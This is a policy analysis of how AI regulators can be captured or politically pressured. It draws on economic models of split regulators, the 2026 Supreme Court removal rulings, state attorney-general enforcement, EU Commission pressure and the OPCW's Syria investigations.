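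The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people have linked it with his essay ever since. Fifty years later, an assessment in ProMarket considered his most famous claim overstated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a version of capture that fits AI, in which large technology firms promote standards that match what they already do, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

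*Dependence on industry* can weaken a regulator even when its staff don't intend to favour any company. They may learn what a model can do mainly from the company that built it, and they may have worked there or hope to work there later.

Politicians can order officials to drop a case or to pursue a company they dislike. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration had halted or dropped hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. A new government may legitimately change its priorities, so the number alone does not show that anyone was protecting friends. As for pursuing opponents, a federal judge in August 2025 blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

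The usual cure for each failure can make another one worse.

| Failure | Usual cure | What the cure can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Favour to industry | Let elected leaders replace the officials | Leaders can also replace officials for being too strict |
| Dependence on industry | Refuse to hire people with industry ties | Fewer staff can check what the companies tell them |
| Orders to drop a case | Protect officials from dismissal | An official who favours the industry also becomes hard to remove |
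| Orders to pursue a disfavoured company | Require several officials to agree | A company can block a case by winning over one of them |

Groups other than AI companies and politicians might also put pressure on an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose work AI threatens, would press a central regulator to protect them. The paper treats this as a reason not to have a central regulator. It could equally be a reason to give the regulator a narrow task, such as checking whether developers keep their safety commitments, because a teachers' union would have little to gain from influencing those checks.

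### Early evidence from AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They named these channels of industry influence most often:

- setting the agenda, for instance by persuading officials that regulation would help China win a race (15 interviews)
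- lobbying and other direct advocacy (13)
- influence over academics, often through funding (10)
- controlling what information officials receive (9)

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out newcomers, which Stigler's theory predicts. One thought such barriers hardly mattered in a business where training a model costs billions of dollars.

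The sample was small and the researchers chose it partly for convenience, so the counts show what these experts noticed, not how often each kind of influence works. The experts also said little about enforcement, because no government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One expert recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said enforcers had let technology companies break some rules for as long as ten years. The enforcers had not understood what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to new systems, so the companies did not have to ask for favours.

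Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome that harms the public and results from industry influence. By that definition, neither a lenient decision nor heavy lobbying is enough to prove capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US agencies in response to 40 AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This runs against some scholars' fear that companies win by burying officials in technical material. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Companies may do most of their persuading in private meetings, which a study of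 comments cannot measure.

Birhane and colleagues instead studied 100 news articles and found 249 examples of 27 capture techniques, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading existing law. They do not claim to measure how much capture there is. Neither study shows whether an enforcer treated a particular developer leniently. Researchers will be able to test that once the FTC and the EU's AI Office have closed some cases and the evidence in them is public.

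### Splitting the regulator

A government could appoint two regulators in case a company wins over one of them. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) used a mathematical model to show that dividing tasks and information among regulators can protect against capture, even if each regulator would put private gain, such as a bribe or the prospect of a well-paid job, before the public interest.

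In a hypothetical case, a developer has committed a breach that would bring a $600 million fine, and either its logs or its internal emails would prove it. If one regulator has found the proof and nobody else is investigating, that regulator's silence is worth $600 million to the developer.

Now suppose that one body examines the logs and another the emails, and each has a 50% chance of finding the proof. If the first finds it and keeps quiet, the second may still expose the breach, so the first body's silence saves the developer only $300 million on average. The government can therefore keep officials honest with smaller rewards and penalties. The developer could try to win over both bodies, but it would then have to keep its dealings with each of them secret.

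It also helps if the regulators keep their evidence secret from each other. An official who has the logs but does not know what is in the emails cannot tell whether silence is worth $600 million to the company or nothing, so the official and the company may fail to agree on a price. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, identify this uncertainty as the main source of the benefit in Laffont and Martimort's model.

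Two regulators protect against capture only if each can act alone. If both must agree to a fine, silence from either one is worth the full $600 million to the developer, which can approach whichever is easier to persuade. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders don't meet this condition, because a verifier's warning has no effect unless the Secretary of Commerce acts on it.

Hiriart and colleagues studied a different split, between the body that inspects a company before an accident and the one that investigates afterwards. They assumed that large secret favours are disproportionately hard to hide. If one body does both jobs, the company can give it the same favour whatever happens. But if a separate investigator might uncover both the misconduct and the favour, the company will give the favour only when that investigator finds nothing. If the investigator succeeds a fifth of the time, a favour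 of $8 million in every case has to rise to $10 million in the other four-fifths to be worth as much on average, and the larger sum is harder to hide.

In Canada, the Department of Transport once set aviation safety standards, ran airports, licensed crews and investigated crashes. The government moved the investigations to a separate board after people questioned whether the department was independent of the industry.

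Setting up a second body costs money, and Hiriart and colleagues expect the split to be worthwhile mainly where inspections are already cheap and routine, but AI inspections are neither. Two bodies would also compete for the same few experts, and a developer would have to answer many questions twice. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, modelled two linked monopolies and found that separate regulators lowered prices but cost taxpayers more than the lower prices were worth, at least when the regulators knew the firms' costs.

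Two regulators can also blame each other. In California the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general sues. If nobody pursues an unreported incident, the office can say it has no power to investigate, and the attorney general can say he received no report. A legislature could reduce this by naming one body that must decide within a fixed time whether to act, while leaving the other free to act regardless.

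In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that having two regulators makes a government's commitments harder to undo. That could help if a developer tries to renegotiate a settlement after an election.

Hiriart and colleagues assume that the two monitors do not conspire. This is reasonable if the monitors are strangers in separate offices, but much less so if one person can dismiss them both.

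### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

Since June 2026 the US president has been able to dismiss the leaders of most federal agencies without showing cause. The case behind this change began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By law a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so Slaughter sued.

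On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the legal limits on the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC exercises that power by making binding rules, deciding cases itself and suing companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commissioners from removal.

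The president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner over a vote on whether to sue an AI company. If the FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others ended with a severe case against one developer and none against a rival with a similar record, the public could not easily tell whether the evidence or the president's preferences explained the difference.

The ruling also changes the case for letting one agency investigate and judge. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, warned that the president now controls the legislative and judicial powers that Congress gave such agencies, as well as their executive powers (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). At the FTC, the same commissioners bring complaints and decide appeals, and the president can dismiss them.

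In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her case continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that Congress may let a president dismiss governors only for cause, and that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond before being dismissed. It did not decide whether the allegation was a good enough cause.

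The Court justified the exception for the Federal Reserve by citing the country's first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, which had operated at a distance from the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for a similar historical precedent before it protects the leaders of any other body from removal. An AI regulator has no close counterpart from that period, so Congress would struggle to give its leaders the same protection.

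### What the Court left open

Several questions remain after the two decisions:

- **Bodies that only investigate.** The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate.
- **Specialised courts.** It did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of bodies such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, who do not have the life tenure of ordinary federal judges.
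- **Lower officials.** The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling casts doubt on protections for officers whom agency heads appoint, for the administrative law judges who hear agencies' cases, and for civil servants.
- **The agencies' powers.** The Court did not decide whether the FTC keeps all its powers without the independence that Congress had attached to them.
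- **Past decisions.** Companies may now challenge existing orders and settlements because of how the agency's leaders held office, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Whether a president can remove lower officials could matter most, because commissioners rarely read logs or interview engineers themselves. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If she is right, a president could remove the one investigator who understood a case and leave the agency's leaders in place.

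Congress still has some options if it wants an AI enforcer that a president cannot easily steer. An investigation board that could not punish anyone, like the one in Senator Markey's bill, perhaps has the best claim to members whom the president cannot fire at will. Even that claim is uncertain, because the justices who dissented from the ruling that overturned *Humphrey's Executor* thought it exposed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and cannot issue fines, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

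Congress could also create a specialised tribunal for AI cases, but the Supreme Court might not let the tribunal's judges keep their protection from removal. The tribunal could hear only disputes that do not require a jury, and its judges could not help if the president had a case dropped before it reached them.

The Congressional Research Service lists procedural options for a commission, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a bare majority to act. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to sue, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree. That would protect a company the president disliked. It would also make cases easier to stop, because a president who wanted no enforcement could dismiss members and leave their seats empty, so that too few remained to cast four votes. A better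 rule might require four votes to open a case against a single company, and four votes to close one once staff had found evidence of a breach.

Whatever design it chooses, Congress should write into the law that the enforcer keeps its powers even if a court strikes down its members' protection from removal. Otherwise a developer could escape a fine for ignoring a safety framework by challenging that protection.

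### The case for officials whom voters can reach

The majority in *Slaughter* made a serious argument that an official whom nobody can remove is not accountable to voters. The Court wrote that when a president controls the agency, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If an independent commission fails to act against a dangerous developer, the president can say he had no control over it, and the public cannot vote the commissioners out.

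Roberts added that officials shielded from the president are still subject to politics. Members of Congress control an agency's budget and can summon its leaders to hearings, and they gain influence when the president loses it. They may represent districts where the companies employ thousands of people.

Letting a president dismiss commissioners can also reduce capture. If a commissioner has grown close to the AI companies and has five years left in a protected term, a president elected on a promise to be tougher would have to wait to replace that commissioner, possibly until the next election.

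This argument is strongest when voters can see what the president has done. A dismissal makes the news, but a phone call asking officials to let an investigation lapse usually does not. Voters also judge a president on many other matters, and few would change their vote over one dropped case against an AI company, even if they heard about it.

A legislature could meet much of the objection by making politicians' instructions public rather than forbidding them. In the United Kingdom, a senior civil servant who thinks a minister's spending plan is improper or poor value can ask for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. Congress could give the staff of an AI enforcer a similar right whenever a political leader told them to open or drop a particular case. The president would still decide, but the public would know that he had. The Congressional Research Service observes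 that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies carry out their work. Such a rule therefore seems easier to defend than a limit on dismissing officials, though a president might still object that the rule exposed confidential advice.

### Safeguards that do not depend on tenure

The other common safeguards each deal with some kinds of pressure and leave others alone.

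| Safeguard | What it does best | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence by statute | Stops an official from abolishing the body by memo | Leave its seats empty |
| Secure funding | Stops legislators from starving an investigation | Appoint a head who will not spend the money |
| Published findings | Makes a dropped case visible | End the case before there is a finding |
| Limits on moving between regulator and industry | Makes it harder to reward a lenient official with a job | Reward the official in other ways, such as speaking fees |
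| A right for outsiders to demand reasons or sue | Keeps a case alive when the enforcer is reluctant | Withhold the evidence the outsiders need |
| Several enforcers in parallel | Keeps pressure on one from ending the matter | Persuade a higher level of government to exclude the others |

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statute behind it, shows why a statutory basis is worth having. But officials can still decline to use the powers a statute gives them, or the money it makes available. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress every year, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by Trump, declined the next payment. A few months later Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

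A levy on developers would be another source of steady income for an AI enforcer. The law should set the levy by a formula, such as a share of each company's spending on computing. If officials had to negotiate the amount every year, they would depend on the goodwill of the companies they were investigating.

Limits on moving between government and companies are harder to get right. One of Wei and colleagues' experts compared AI with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s and expected such moves to be frequent, because most credible leaders on AI policy have ties to the industry. Another expected companies to hire more former officials once a firm's survival could depend on how a single line of law was interpreted. A lifetime ban on working for developers would drive most engineers away from the regulator. Fewer would be deterred by a paid one-year break during which departing officials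 could not join a company they had investigated. New recruits could stay off cases about their former employer but work on cases about its competitors.

Outsiders can be a check on an official who is too close to the industry. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, modelled advocacy groups as watchdogs that use public hearings to challenge a regulator who may have come to identify with the companies. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that universities and campaigners would bring useful evidence to such hearings, though mostly from published research. These groups can't see a developer's private logs.

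American law gives watchdog groups little recourse when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. In EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission need not investigate every complaint, but it must give reasons for rejecting one, and the complainant can challenge those reasons in court. A similar right in AI cases would impose little burden. An enforcer that closed an investigation could have 60 days to publish what it had examined and why it stopped, and a judge could send the decision back if the reasons did not fit the evidence.

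A right to sue the developer directly would go further. Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizen with a stake in the matter can sue a polluter after giving the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, which gives the government a chance to act first. The citizen can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. Someone who lives beside a polluted river can usually show how the pollution affects them, but it would be much harder to show a personal stake in an AI company's failure to run a promised test, so legislators would have to decide who could sue. They might choose organisations with a record of work on AI safety, and bar competitors, who could use a lawsuit to obtain secrets or delay a release.

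### Enforcers who answer to different voters

In the United States, state attorneys general are the strongest evidence that an official can be both independent and democratically accountable. Voters elect them in 43 states, including California, and the president cannot dismiss them. Republican Alabama and Democratic California have both pursued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a developer with allies in one party could still be pursued by officials from the other.

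Attorneys general often run for governor or senator, and suing an unpopular technology company can help their campaigns. Companies can also spend money on elections. Birhane and colleagues note that technology investors and executives have put tens of millions of dollars into a political fund to promote policies the industry likes. An attorney general whose state depends on AI for tax revenue might prefer not to investigate. Having many attorneys general makes it more likely that one will sue over a real breach, but also that one will sue without good grounds. The need to prove the case in court limits the harm from groundless suits, though a company may spend millions of dollars before it wins.

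Congress could remove the safeguard of state enforcement through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The debate about preemption is usually about who should write the rules, and companies can fairly object if fifty states impose fifty different sets. Who may enforce the rules is a separate question, since Congress could set one national standard for safety frameworks and let every state sue over breaches of it. It did something similar for children's online privacy in 1998, with one federal standard that both the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce.

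Since *Slaughter*, it matters more whether Congress preempts state enforcement as well as state rules. If it preempted both, the president could fire at will every official able to seek a penalty under federal AI law. Dividing the work between the FTC, the Justice Department and a new AI agency would hardly help, because the president could give all three the same order. The FRONTIER Act would keep a role for states that opt in, but a federal lawsuit could block or suspend that role.

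The executive branch has also tried to limit the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order does not ban state regulation, although Birhane and colleagues describe it as a ban. The team has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, which is difficult when the law is a general one against deception, like the one California is using against OpenAI.

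No American president can dismiss the European Commission. Its members promise not to take instructions from any government, and only the European Parliament can force the whole Commission out. But a foreign government can still retaliate against its decisions. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services. It had reportedly delayed the fine for several days after the EU's trade commissioner raised concerns about relations with Washington. Trump responded to the fine by threatening a trade investigation. In December the US government banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

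The Commission fined Google despite the pressure. It could find pressure harder to resist in an AI case, because it both negotiates trade for the whole EU and decides whether to fine developers. The same commissioners would weigh a breach by OpenAI against possible tariffs on European cars. The AI Act also gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so no national regulator could take over if it yielded, whereas California can continue if Washington drops a case. EU legislators could let a national authority investigate when the Commission has not answered a serious complaint within six months, though a small country might be even easier to threaten than the Commission.

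### The investigators of chemical weapons in Syria

An arms control case shows what can happen when a powerful government wants an investigation to end. During Syria's civil war, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two.

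The Security Council had given the team a limited term, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a renewal. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the team's methods and its conclusion that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Russia vetoed renewal several times in autumn 2017, and the team closed that November.

The OPCW's treaty gives no country a veto, and in June 2018 its member states voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report, published in April 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights.

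The joint team was easy to stop because it needed fresh permission to continue, so its opponents did not have to disprove its findings or assemble a majority against it. A legislature should therefore give an AI investigation body a permanent mandate that ends only if a majority votes to end it. Otherwise a single committee chairman might be able to end the body by not holding a vote.

The work survived because a second institution already had inspectors, laboratories and a budget, and used a different voting rule to make decisions. State attorneys general could fill that role in a case against an AI developer, provided they had their own copies of the evidence.

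Syria refused to let the second team into the country, and Russia could still veto any punishment by the Security Council. Changing institutions also caused delays. The team did not publish its finding on the April 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, which killed 43 people, until January 2023.
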